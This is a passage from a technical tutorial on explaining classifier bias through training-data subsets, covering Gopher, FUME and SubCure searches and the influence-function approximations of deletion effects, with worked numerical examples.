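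Gopher then estimates the responsibility of the other five pairs and keeps a child only if its $R$ is higher than that of both parents. Only "female, under 30" and "female, renting" pass. This rule saves less work than the support threshold because Gopher has to estimate a child's responsibility before rejecting the child, so the rule saves work only on longer patterns.

The two remaining pairs share the condition "female", so Gopher merges them into "female, under 30, renting". That pattern covers only 4% of the records, so the third level is empty and the search ends.

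The support threshold affects which patterns the search can return, as well as its speed. Pradhan and colleagues argue that very small patterns are unlikely to point to systematic problems. In their experiments with thresholds as low as 1%, no small pattern reduced the bias by much, and patterns with about 27% support dominated the top of the list.

### Ranking the patterns and limiting their overlap

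Gopher ranks the patterns it has kept, of all lengths together, by responsibility divided by support. Pradhan and colleagues call this score *interestingness*:

$$U = \frac{R}{p}$$

A score of 1 means that deleting 10% of the data removes 10% of the bias. In the example, "female, under 30" comes first with 5.0, followed by "female, renting" with 4.2. "Under 30" and "renting" tie at 2.0, and Gopher breaks ties arbitrarily.

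Without a further rule, the list could fill up with slight variations on one pattern. Gopher therefore goes down the ranking and skips any pattern that overlaps too much with one it has already chosen. The *containment score* of a new pattern is the fraction of its records that also belong to the earlier pattern:

$$C(\text{new}, \text{earlier}) = \frac{\text{records in both}}{\text{records in new}}$$

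Suppose the limit is 0.3. Gopher first chooses "female, under 30". "Female, renting" has 100 records, 40 of which are also in the first pattern, so its containment is 0.4 and Gopher skips it. Gopher also skips "under 30", because 90 of its 200 records are in the first pattern, a containment of 0.45. "Renting" has a containment of 0.2, so Gopher chooses it second. With a limit of 0.5, the top three would instead be "female, under 30", "female, renting" and either "under 30" or "renting", depending on how the tie is broken.

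The containment score is asymmetric. All 90 records in "female, under 30" are also in "female", but they make up only 22.5% of that larger group. With a limit of 0.3, "female" therefore ranks third, even though it contains the entire top-ranked pattern. The limit removes a small pattern that lies inside a higher-ranked larger one, but it can let through a large pattern that contains a higher-ranked smaller one. The filter is fast, taking at most 90 milliseconds in the German Credit timings.

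Inaccurate estimates of $R$ can make the ranking wrong, as probably happened on Adult. Pradhan and colleagues note that "married" covers about 47% of the records and that deleting those records removes almost all the bias, but they say the pattern missed the top three because of its low interestingness. However, if the deletion removes about 95% of the bias, the pattern's score is 0.95 / 0.47, or about 2.0. The three patterns that Gopher did report score 1.5, 1.8 and 0.8 when calculated from the measured bias reductions, so "married" should have ranked above all of them. It probably ranked lower because Gopher used estimates, which the researchers say greatly understated the effect of deletions for this neural network.

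### How the parent rule can lose the best pattern

In the example, Gopher drops "under 30, renting" because deleting its records removes less of the gap than deleting those of either parent. Deleting its 60 records removes 38% of the gap, while deleting the 200 records in either "under 30" or "renting" removes 40%. The dropped pattern would have ranked first on interestingness, with a score of 6.3 compared with 2.0 for each parent.

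Gopher prunes by $R$ but ranks by interestingness, which is $R$ divided by support. Pradhan and colleagues correctly observe that a child with a higher $R$ than both parents must also have a higher interestingness, since its support cannot be larger. But a child with a slightly lower $R$ and far fewer records can also have a higher interestingness than its parents, and Gopher prunes it.

They justify the rule by arguing that longer patterns are harder to interpret, so an extra condition should increase the effect on bias. That is a fair reason to prefer "renting" to a longer pattern covering nearly the same people, but it is less convincing when the longer pattern cuts the number of records to inspect from 200 to 60.

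The paper is not entirely consistent about the rule. The formal algorithm compares the patterns' effects on bias, but in the discussion of an example lattice, Gopher drops a pattern because its interestingness is lower than that of its parents. That version would keep "under 30, renting", but the search would probably take longer because children have less support and so tend to have higher interestingness.

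No version of the rule is safe in the way the support threshold is, because a child's support can't exceed its parent's, but its responsibility can. Surve and Pradhan call their version a heuristic because responsibility scores aren't additive, as in the example of branches A and B.

### How FairDebugger and FUME prune

Surve and Pradhan use the same kind of lattice for random forests, first in FairDebugger and then in FUME. Like Gopher, both systems skip contradictory patterns and set a minimum support, but they differ from it in other ways.

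They add a maximum support, and their main experiments look for subsets with 5% to 15% of the data. A pattern above the maximum stays in the search because its children may be the right size, but it does not appear in the results. In the bank example, "female" could still produce "female, under 30" but could not be in the top three itself. The user also sets a maximum number of conditions per pattern.

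FairDebugger offers two versions of the parent rule. One compares contributions to the bias directly, as Gopher's algorithm does. The other first divides each contribution by the subset's size, which would keep "under 30, renting" in the search. The later FUME paper describes only the direct comparison, which would discard that subset.

Another rule expands a pattern only if deleting it would reduce the bias. (Both papers write this condition as $\varphi > 0$. Under their definition, a positive $\varphi$ means the bias grew, but their explanation of the rule makes clear that the bias should fall.) This rule can also lose good patterns. Suppose deleting all the married people in a dataset would slightly widen the gap, but deleting only the married men would narrow it. FUME would drop "married" at the first level and never build "married, male". Gopher keeps every single condition with enough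 support, so it could still find that pattern.

FairDebugger and FUME rank subsets by their contribution alone, without dividing by support, and have no overlap limit, so their top subsets can be nearly identical. In FUME's results for the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a US survey of healthcare use, four of the top five patterns consist of people with a cancer diagnosis. One is defined by cancer alone, and the other three also exclude people with chronic bronchitis, emphysema or cognitive limitations, respectively. The cancer-only pattern covers 6.17% of the data and the one that excludes bronchitis covers 5.86%, so the two contain nearly the same people. Gopher's overlap limit would have left room for other patterns.

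The pruning is effective. On German Credit, FUME started from 69 single conditions and explored 59 patterns with one condition, 1,322 with two, 502 with three and 416 with four. There are 52,394 ways to choose three conditions from 69, so FUME avoided about 99% of them. Surve and Pradhan report that it pruned 99.94% of the possible three-condition patterns, but this overstates the reduction. They count all 873,181 pairs of the 1,322 two-condition patterns as possible, and most of those pairs cannot merge because they have no condition in common.

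Even so, the searches can be slow. These are FUME's running times for statistical parity. ACS Income contains records of Californians from the 2015 American Community Survey.

| Dataset | Records × features | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 21,000 | 131 s |
| Adult | 452,220 | 688 s |
| MEPS | 465,402 | 2,388 s |
| Stop, Question and Frisk | 1,160,736 | 5,268 s |
| ACS Income | 1,398,330 | 8,615 s |

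From the smallest dataset to the largest, the running time grew 66-fold while the size grew 67-fold, which is close to proportional, although Surve and Pradhan describe the growth as exponential for the larger datasets. MEPS took 3.5 times as long as Adult, even though the two are almost the same size by this measure. MEPS has only a quarter as many people but 42 features instead of 10, and extra features multiply the number of patterns. In a separate test on synthetic data, the number of values per feature had no clear effect on the time, because the rules pruned many of the additional patterns.

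### A cheaper search with a decision tree

Pradhan and colleagues compared Gopher's lattice with a simpler search. They estimated the effect of each training record separately and trained a decision tree to predict these effects from the records' features. Each path down the tree is a pattern, and the method picks the paths whose records have the largest combined effect. The tree considers far fewer patterns than the lattice because each split builds on the ones above it.

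The table compares the best pattern from each method's top three, using measured bias reduction divided by support:

| Dataset | Gopher | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 55.2% / 5.0% = 11.0 | 33.1% / 5.6% = 5.9 |
| Adult | 11.0% / 6.3% = 1.8 | 11.0% / 5.9% = 1.9 |
| Stop, Question and Frisk | 25.6% / 16.9% = 1.5 | 27.0% / 13.2% = 2.0 |

Gopher's best pattern did much better than the tree's on German Credit, but the tree's was slightly better on Adult and clearly better on the police data. The larger search therefore did not reliably find a better top pattern. However, the tree's structure on German Credit depended on which software library the researchers used to train the classifier, so a developer would have had good reason to wonder which tree to believe. With one library the tree split first on age, the sensitive attribute, and with the other it split first on the instalment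 rate.

### Is there a fast method that always finds the best subset?

*Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (Gabbay, Guan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem with SubCure, a system that tests how much a causal conclusion depends on a few records. The user gives SubCure an estimated treatment effect, such as the effect of owning a house on credit risk, and a target range. SubCure then looks for the smallest set of records whose deletion would move the estimate into that range.

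Gabbay and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. That means it is NP-hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer quickly by deleting the records and recalculating the effect. Their proof starts from subset sum, a classic hard problem that asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Choosing records to bring an average into a narrow range is hard for similar reasons. The result also holds when SubCure may delete only the records that match a single pattern.

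The proof concerns treatment effects, not model bias. In the simplest case, a treatment effect is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, which has the same form as a statistical parity gap. But deleting a record changes one of those averages directly, whereas it changes a classifier's bias only through retraining, and the bias is then measured on other people.

*Data Debugging is NP-hard for Classifiers Trained with SGD* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is closer in one way, because it does involve retraining. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a model in many small steps, each based on a few records.) The paper shows that it is NP-hard to find a subset of the training data that gives a more accurate classifier after retraining. This result doesn't address bias either, so a fast exact search for the most responsible subset remains theoretically possible, though there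 is little reason to expect one.

SubCure searches for patterns in the opposite direction to Gopher. It starts from a pattern with a condition on every available feature and removes one condition at a time. It chooses conditions at random, but favours those whose removal has previously moved the estimate towards the target. Since removing a condition can only add records to the group, SubCure abandons an attempt once the group becomes too large and starts again from another such pattern. Gabbay and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 attempts and groups of up to 20% of the data.

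Exhaustive search was infeasible even on German Credit, so SubCure was checked against the true optimum on small synthetic datasets. The patterns it found were comparable in size to the optimal ones, but when there was only one dominant answer, SubCure sometimes failed to find it.

SubCure updates its regression after each deletion instead of fitting it again. These updates cut the running time from 51 seconds to 2.8 when it deleted individual records from German Credit. They helped less when it deleted groups of up to several thousand records from a larger dataset about twins, and could take longer than a new fit. For a model as quick to fit as linear regression, exact refitting can therefore be faster as well as more accurate.

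SubCure can also delete individual records that share no pattern, and its results show that a search restricted to patterns can miss much smaller deletions. In German Credit, deleting 42 individually chosen records, or 4.2% of the data, lowered the estimated effect of owning a house from 0.13 to below 0.01. The best pattern SubCure found covering at most 20% of the data had 126 records, and deleting them lowered the effect only to 0.06. In the twins data, deleting 270 individual records was enough to reach the target, whereas the smallest successful pattern covered 4,401. If model bias behaves similarly, records that no short pattern describes could be responsible for much of a gap, and a search like Gopher's would not find them.

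## How do gradients estimate the effect without retraining?

Deleting a few records usually moves the minimum of the average loss only a short way. We can therefore estimate the retrained parameters from the slope and curvature of the loss at the old minimum, without training again. An *influence function* is the simplest such estimate.

### How far the parameters move

In this section, $S$ and $T$ are subsets of the training records (earlier, $S$ was the attribute that defines the two groups). Training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $\mathcal{L}$, so the gradient there is zero:

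$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) = 0$$

The records still pull in different directions at this point, but their pulls cancel out. If we delete $S$, retraining minimises what is left of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in S} L(z, \theta)$$

(We can keep dividing by $n$, although fewer records remain, because a constant factor changes the height of the curve and leaves its minimum in the same place.) At the new minimum, $\theta^* + \Delta$, the gradient of this smaller loss is zero:

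$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^* + \Delta) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in S} \nabla L(z, \theta^* + \Delta) = 0$$

Solving this equation exactly would amount to retraining, so we make two approximations. If $\Delta$ is small, the gradient of the full loss changes at a rate given by the Hessian $H$, so it goes from zero to about $H\Delta$. We also evaluate the gradients of the deleted records at the old parameters, where their sum is $g_S$. The equation becomes $H\Delta - g_S/n \approx 0$, and therefore

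$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_S$$

Deleting $S$ removes its contribution to the loss gradient, which leaves a gradient of $-g_S/n$. The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, converts this into the distance the parameters must move to bring the gradient back to zero. That distance is large where the loss has little curvature.

We can check this on the four borrowers from the first section, three of whom repaid. The best $\theta$ is 1.10, which gives everyone a predicted 75% chance of repaying. A borrower who repaid has a gradient of 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and the Hessian is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The formula predicts that deleting this borrower moves $\theta$ by −0.25 / (4 × 0.1875) = −0.33, which lowers the predicted chance to 68%. Retraining moves $\theta$ by −0.41, which lowers the chance to 67%. The estimate is close, considering that we deleted a quarter of the data.

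*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) uses a slightly different version that spreads the deleted records' weight over the remaining ones. This multiplies the estimate by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the training data deleted. In this example the result is −0.44, and the true answer lies between the two estimates. When the subset is 5% of the data, the estimates differ by only about 5%.

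The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a result depends on a few unusual observations. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Jaeckel (1972), Hampel (1974) and Cook (1977). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) used it to find the training examples most responsible for a machine-learning model's prediction. The formula in that paper starts with a minus sign because it gives the effect of adding weight to an example. Removing one of $n$ examples adds a weight of $-1/n$, so the two minus signs cancel.

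Koh and Liang point out that in logistic regression, the records that the model predicts badly tend to have the most influence. A record's gradient is the predicted probability minus the actual outcome, multiplied by the features. If the model gave two borrowers with identical features a 95% chance of repaying, and one repaid while the other defaulted, the defaulter's gradient is 19 times as large. A prediction can be this far off because of a data error or because the person was unusual.

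### What the formula assumes

Gopher requires two derivatives of any model. The derivation also needs the loss to be strictly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), so that $H$ has an inverse. If a bank's data had one column for income in dollars and another for the same income in cents, the model could shift weight between them without changing any prediction. The loss would be flat in that direction, and $H$ would have no inverse.

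Even a strictly convex loss may have no minimum after the deletion. If we delete the only borrower who defaulted, everyone left in the data repaid, and the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ goes to infinity. The formula instead predicts that $\theta$ moves by exactly 1, which gives an 89% chance of repaying. Koh and colleagues add a small penalty on large parameters to the training loss, which prevents both problems.

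The last assumption is that training reached the minimum. If it stopped early, the gradient at $\theta^*$ isn't zero, and some of the change after retraining would have happened even without deleting any data. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues) cites earlier work showing that the approximation gets gradually worse with distance from the minimum, so stopping slightly short of it adds little error. Logistic regression can meet all three assumptions, but neural networks generally don't have a convex loss.

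We also ignored how the deleted records' own gradients change as the parameters move. This matters little for one record in a thousand but more for a large subset, so Gopher's search uses a corrected estimate.

### From the parameters to the gap

The developer wants to know the change in the bias $F$, which depends on the parameters. The chain rule of calculus multiplies how far each parameter moves by how fast the gap changes with that parameter, and adds the products:

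$$F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}} \approx \nabla F(\theta^*)^\top \Delta = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla F^\top H^{-1} g_S$$

Here $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the gap, measured on the test data, and $H$ and $g_S$ come from the training data. Dividing by $F_{\text{before}}$ and reversing the sign gives an estimate of $R$.

Suppose a model with two parameters has 100 training records and a gap of 0.20, and that

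$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Because this Hessian is diagonal, multiplying by its inverse just means dividing the first number by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. The table compares two candidate subsets:

| | Subset $S$ | Subset $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Summed gradient | (−2, 1) | (−2.5, −0.2) |
| Estimated parameter shift | (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.125, −0.02) |
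| Change in gap from first parameter | 0.6 × −0.1 = −0.06 | 0.6 × −0.125 = −0.075 |
| Change in gap from second parameter | −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02 | −0.2 × −0.02 = +0.004 |
| Estimated removal effect | −0.08 | −0.071 |
| Estimated $R$ | 0.40 | 0.355 |

Deleting $T$ moves the first parameter further than deleting $S$ does, but it moves the second slightly in a direction that widens the gap a little. Deleting $S$ moves both parameters in directions that narrow the gap, so $S$ ranks higher.

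### Why the gap needs a smooth stand-in

The chain rule requires the gradient of $F$, and a gap in yes-or-no decisions doesn't have a useful one. As in the example of the two branches, raising a woman's predicted chance of repaying changes the gap only if it takes her past the cut-off. With 20 women in the test set, the gap then jumps by 0.05. The gap's gradient is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the formula would give almost every subset a responsibility of zero.

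Researchers therefore replace the decisions with something that changes smoothly. For statistical parity, the natural choice is the predicted probability:

$$\tilde{F} = \text{average predicted probability for men} - \text{average predicted probability for women}$$

For equal opportunity, we can take the same averages over only the test applicants who would repay. Sattigeri and colleagues use differences between average model outputs for both statistical parity and equalised odds, which is stricter than equal opportunity because it also compares the people who would default. For predictive parity, we need to divide each group's summed probabilities for those who would repay by its summed probabilities for everyone.

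Pradhan and colleagues define statistical parity by the classifier's decisions, but they also use the gradient of statistical parity, so Gopher must compute that gradient from a smooth version. Zhu and colleagues describe Gopher's version as the difference between the probabilities predicted for the two groups, which, taken literally, is $\tilde{F}$.

*Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2022) uses the model's raw score instead. In logistic regression, this score is the weighted sum of the features before the model converts it to a probability. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) calls this kind of substitution a linear relaxation and traces it to earlier work on fair training.

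Wang and colleagues add up the scores of one group, subtract those of the other, and divide by the total number of people rather than by the size of each group. The result can be misleading when the groups differ in size. If 70 men and 30 women all had a score of 1, the result would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, although the model treats everyone the same. Their experiment on the Adult data avoids this problem because they resampled the records to balance the groups. They also analyse the covariance between group and score, which avoids the problem even with unequal groups because it is proportional to the difference between the two group averages.

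Any stand-in can disagree with the real gap. Suppose the model gives every man in the test set a 60% chance of repaying and every woman 45%. The gap in decisions is 1, because the classifier approves all the men and none of the women, but the gap in average probability is only 0.15. Here is what happens if deleting a subset raises the women's probability and leaves the men's alone:

| Women's probability after deletion | $R$ from average probabilities | $R$ from decisions |
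|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.27 | 0 |
| 51% | 0.40 | 1 |

The stand-in registers the two deletions as fairly similar, while for the applicants one changes nothing and the other removes the whole gap. Real test sets are less extreme, since people's probabilities are spread out and some of them are always near the cut-off. But a high estimated $R$ can still come from changes in probability that alter few decisions. (Whichever version we use, the original gap in the denominator has to be of the same kind. Dividing a change in average probability by a gap in decisions would give a meaningless fraction.)

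*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls this disagreement the surrogate-fairness gap and explains that it is unavoidable unless the stand-in is the step function itself. The paper finds that the gap tends to be larger for stand-ins with no upper limit, such as the raw score. For example, the classifier approves both an applicant with a score of 2 (a probability of 88%) and one with a score of 10 (99.995%), but the raw score counts the second five times as heavily.

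*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) lists other options, including the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Logistic regression applies the sigmoid to the raw score to get the predicted probability. A steeper sigmoid would be closer to a yes-or-no step, but then only people near the cut-off would affect the gradient, and a small shift in the parameters could change the slope completely.

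### Predicting the gap or measuring it

The chain rule treats the gap as a straight line near $\theta^*$. We can avoid this by adding the estimated shift to the parameters, running the resulting classifier on the test set, and measuring its gap directly:

$$F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}} \approx F(\theta^* + \Delta) - F(\theta^*)$$

Direct evaluation doesn't require a smooth stand-in if we estimated $\Delta$ from the training loss, because it doesn't use the gradient of $F$. It also can't produce an impossible gap. Suppose one of the 20 women in the test set has a raw score of −0.3, or a 42.6% chance of repaying, and the shift raises her score by 0.4. The straight line gives an increase of 9.8 points in her probability, and direct evaluation gives 9.9. If the shift raised her score by 4, however, the straight line would put her probability at 140%, when the correct value is 98%.

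Direct evaluation also detects her approval. In both cases she crosses the 50% cut-off, which narrows the gap in decisions by five percentage points. With the smaller shift, the gap in average probability narrows by only half a point. But this result depends on which test applicants are near the cut-off, so two similar subsets can get noticeably different scores. Many small subsets will also tie at zero because removing them changes nobody's decision.

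Measuring the gap directly doesn't correct a mistake in $\Delta$. It also takes another pass through the test set for each subset, which is much faster than retraining but much slower than adding up stored numbers.

Pradhan and colleagues use the chain rule for influence functions, but they evaluate the gap directly when they estimate a deletion by a step of gradient descent. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the Hessian, because the methods also differ in how they calculate bias from the parameters. Similarly, Koh and colleagues use a linear approximation for their influence estimates and direct evaluation for their more accurate method of moving the parameters.

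### Why one calculation serves every subset

Nothing in the first-order formula depends on the subset except $g_S$, and $g_S$ is just a sum over its records. This is why Gopher has to compute the Hessian and the $n$ gradients only once. It is even faster to combine the Hessian and the gradient of the gap first:

$$v = H^{-1}\nabla F, \qquad F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in S} v^\top \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

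In the worked example, $v$ = (3, −2). Its dot product with the summed gradient of $S$ is 3 × −2 + (−2) × 1 = −8, and dividing by 100 gives −0.08, as before. Each training record now has a single number, so estimating the effect of a pattern that covers 50 records means adding 50 numbers. If the developer switches fairness metrics, they only need to recalculate $v$ and these numbers.

Additivity also makes it possible to choose the best subset of records to remove without a search, which Sattigeri and colleagues use. Finding that subset by retraining would require a model for each of the $2^n$ possible subsets. If the estimates add up, the best subset consists of every record whose estimated removal effect is negative. In practice, that subset can be far too large for the approximation to hold. Sattigeri and colleagues found that it worked better to drop only the $k$ most influential records,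 choosing the $k$ that gave the smallest gap on a separate validation set.

The method adds the estimated shift to the model's parameters instead of retraining the model without the chosen records. This reduced the statistical parity gap on test data from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult, from 0.22 to 0.01 on Coverage, and from 0.17 to 0.03 on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. These are large improvements in the edited models, but a model retrained without the same records might have a different gap. The results are therefore better evidence that the method can repair models than that the dropped records were causally responsible for the bias.

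*IFFair* (2025) also uses influence functions for repair, but it changes the weights of training records instead of dropping any. The aim is to reduce the difference in influence between groups.

### When the Hessian is too large to compute

According to Koh and Liang, computing and inverting the Hessian takes about $nd^2 + d^3$ operations for a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ training records. With 1,000 records and 21 parameters, that is around 450,000 operations, which a laptop can do almost instantly. With a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries and would take up about four terabytes, and inverting it would take around $10^{18}$ operations.

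The formula only needs $v$, though, which is a list of $d$ numbers. We can find it without ever writing down the Hessian, by looking for the $v$ that satisfies $Hv = \nabla F$. This requires a way to multiply $H$ by a given vector. The result, called a *Hessian-vector product*, is the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters move in the direction of that vector:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^* + hv) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)}{h} \qquad \text{for a small number } h$$

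Two gradients are therefore enough for a good approximation. Software normally uses an exact method that Pearlmutter published in 1994, which takes about as long as computing a gradient.

Koh and Liang describe two ways to find $v$ from Hessian-vector products. The first, conjugate gradients, is a standard method for solving large systems of equations. It starts from a guess and improves it using one product per round. An exact answer can take $d$ rounds, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer.

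The other way replaces the inverse with a series. For a single number it works like this:

$$\frac{1}{0.2} = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots = 5$$

The same series works for a matrix, with $I - H$ in place of 0.8, where $I$ is the matrix equivalent of 1. Each further term takes one more Hessian-vector product, which can be estimated from a single randomly chosen record. The estimates are noisy, so Koh and Liang average several runs. On 55,000 images of handwritten digits, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results, and one run was enough to identify the most influential images.

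The series can converge slowly. Twenty terms give 4.94 instead of 5 for a curvature of 0.2, but only 8.8 instead of 10 for a curvature of 0.1. Flat directions, where a deletion can move the parameters furthest, therefore need the most terms. If the curvature is negative or too large, the series doesn't converge.

Sattigeri and colleagues avoid the series for this reason. Their method builds up an estimate of $v$ from the gradients of the training records, one record at a time, and stores only a few lists of $d$ numbers. Its estimate of the Hessian is off by an unknown scaling factor, so they try several factors and keep the one that gives the smallest gap on the validation set. That works for their purpose, which is to make a model fairer. A wrong factor wouldn't change the ranking of subsets, because it multiplies every estimate equally. But it would also multiply every $R$, so a reported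 responsibility of 0.4 might really be 0.2 or 0.8.

### Replacing the Hessian with a step size

Gopher has a second estimate that doesn't use the Hessian. Training by gradient descent moves the parameters downhill in small steps, each equal to the gradient times a step size $\eta$, also called the learning rate. Pradhan and colleagues take a single step of this kind from the old parameters, using the gradient of the loss without $S$:

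$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* - \eta\left(\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^*) - \frac{1}{n}g_S\right)$$

Because $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)$ is zero at the optimum, this simplifies to

$$\Delta_{\text{step}} = \frac{\eta}{n}\, g_S$$

This is the influence formula with $H^{-1}$ replaced by $\eta$. (In the paper's formula for the loss after deletion, the factor is $1/|S|$ instead of $1/n$. That must be a slip, since it would subtract the records of a 5% subset at 20 times their actual weight. The formula for the step itself has $1/n$.)

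Using one step size for every direction means ignoring that the loss bends more in some directions than in others. If we apply the chain rule to both shifts in the worked example, the ranking changes:

| | Subset $S$ | Subset $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.08 | −0.071 |
| One gradient step | −0.014 $\eta$ | −0.0146 $\eta$ |

The gradient step ranks $T$ above $S$, and changing $\eta$ can't correct this because $\eta$ multiplies both estimates. The influence function gives more weight to the second parameter, on which the two subsets differ most, because the loss is flatter there and a gradient of a given size moves the parameter twice as far.

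The size of the estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of learning rate, $\eta$. With a typical $\eta$ of 0.1, the estimated responsibility of $S$ is 0.007, compared with 0.40 from the influence function. The gradient step would need $\eta$ = 5.7 to give 0.40. Pradhan and colleagues report that they had to adjust the learning rate over several iterations, which is partly why this method was slow.

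The result also depends on the features' units. Suppose the second parameter is the weight on savings, and we change the currency so that every savings figure becomes 1.41 times as large. An unpenalised logistic regression would make the same predictions with a smaller weight, and the influence estimates would stay the same. But the second entry in the Hessian would double to 0.2, matching the first, and a gradient step with $\eta$ = 5 would give −0.08 and −0.071, the same as the influence function. Putting the features on a common scale before training can therefore make the gradient step more reliable, though it doesn't help with correlated features.

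Koh and Liang show on real data how leaving out the Hessian can distort the estimate. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and estimated how each training image affected the loss on one test image of a 7. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to harm. But many of the harmful images were 7s, written so differently from the test image that they made the model less confident about it. The same kind of error could lead us to attribute a gap to all of one group's records when only some of them had widened it.

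Gopher still needs the gradient step for its other type of explanation, which changes records instead of deleting them. Finding the best change requires adjusting the records repeatedly, and the gradient step's simpler formula makes that manageable.

Wang and colleagues also use a single gradient step without a Hessian. They imagine undoing the training step that a record contributed, and follow the effect to the model's score for another person. The estimated change is

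$$\frac{\eta}{n} \times \Theta \times (\text{slope of the record's loss with respect to its score})$$

Here $\Theta$, the *neural tangent kernel*, measures how much the two people's scores depend on the same parameters. If $\Theta$ is zero, removing one person's record has no estimated effect on the other's score.

However, their question differs from Gopher's. They study models trained with a fairness penalty added to the loss, and their fairness scores measure each record's influence through that penalty. In their main test, they removed the records whose scores were smallest in absolute size and trained a new model with the penalty on the rest. On Adult, the gap fell much further than with other ways of pruning once less than 40% of the data remained, although it rose again below 10%. So the scores are useful for choosing records to train a fairer model on. But the test keeps the most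 influential records regardless of whether each one widens or narrows the gap, so it doesn't show that deleting the records with the highest estimated responsibility would reduce bias.

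## Why do the estimates go wrong for groups, and what corrects them?

The first-order influence estimate for a group of records is the sum of the estimates for its members, and each of those assumes that all the other records are still in the training data. But if we delete 200 records one at a time, the last deletion affects a model trained without the other 199, and deleting a record usually changes that model more. The error is small for a few records but can be very large for a large group.

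### Deleting 20 values from a mean

The simplest case is a model with one parameter, $\theta$, fitted to 100 numbers $z$ by minimising the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean of the numbers. Suppose we delete 20 of them, whose mean is 1 below the overall mean. How far does $\theta$ rise?

The 20 deleted numbers were below the overall mean by a total of 20, so the other 80 are above it by a total of 20. The new mean is therefore 20/80 = 0.25 higher. Here is what each method gives:

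| Method | Calculation | Rise in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 20 / 80 | 0.25 |
| Summed influence | 20 / 100 | 0.20 |
| Second-order expansion | 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Newton step | 0.20 / (1 − 0.2) | 0.25 |
| Rescaled influence | 0.20 / (1 − 0.01) | 0.202 |

We can picture each number as a spring attached to $\theta$. Deleting 20 numbers removes 20 springs, which changes the total pull on $\theta$ and leaves fewer springs to resist its movement. Summed influence accounts for the change in pull correctly (the gradients of the deleted records add up to 20), but divides it by the stiffness of all 100 springs instead of the remaining 80.

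The Newton step divides by the stiffness of the remaining springs, which gives the exact answer. The second-order expansion keeps only the first two terms of a series for the same answer, 0.20 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …). Rescaled influence treats the deletion as 20 separate deletions that each leave 99 springs, so it accounts for the loss of each record's own spring but not the other 19.

The error has the opposite sign when we add data. If we add 20 numbers whose mean is 1 below the overall mean, $\theta$ falls by 20/120 = 0.17, but the influence estimate is still 0.20. Koh and colleagues point out that influence tends to understate the effect of removing a group and overstate the effect of adding one.

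### The Newton step

For a general model, we go back to the condition that the gradient of the remaining loss is zero at the new minimum. The first-order derivation evaluated the gradients of the deleted records at the old parameters. If we also let those gradients change as the parameters move, the condition becomes

$$H\Delta - \frac{1}{n}g_S - pH_S\Delta \approx 0$$

where $p$ is the fraction of the records in $S$ and $H_S$ is the average Hessian of those records. Solving for the shift gives

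$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}} = (H - pH_S)^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}g_S$$

The matrix $H - pH_S$ is the curvature that remains after the deletion. For squared loss, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the Newton step lands exactly on the new minimum. For logistic regression, the step lands close to the minimum. When we deleted one of the four borrowers in the earlier example, retraining moved $\theta$ by −0.41. The first-order estimate was −0.33, and the Newton step gives −0.44. The Newton step goes slightly too far because it assumes that the curvature per borrower stays at 0.19, but the curvature rises to 0.22 as $\theta$ moves.

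If we write $a = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_S$ for the first-order estimate, we can expand the Newton step as a series:

$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}} = a + pH^{-1}H_S\,a + (pH^{-1}H_S)^2 a + \dots$$

The first term is summed influence, and the first two terms together are the second-order expansion in the table. The matrix $pH^{-1}H_S$ measures the subset's share of the model's total curvature in each direction. For the mean, that share is $p$, or 20%. But in a model with several parameters, a small subset can supply most of the curvature in one direction.

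This matters for bias because a protected group is often a small part of the data. Suppose a bank has 2,000 records, only 100 of them about women, and a model fitted by squared loss predicts the average repayment rate for each sex. Branches A and B each hold 40 of the women's records and have wrongly marked many of the women as defaulters, so only half of these 80 women appear to have repaid. Of the other 20 women, 18 repaid. The model therefore predicts 58% for women. If it predicts 90% for men, the gap in average predicted probability is 32 points. Deleting both branches' records of women raises the women's rate to 90% and closes the gap.

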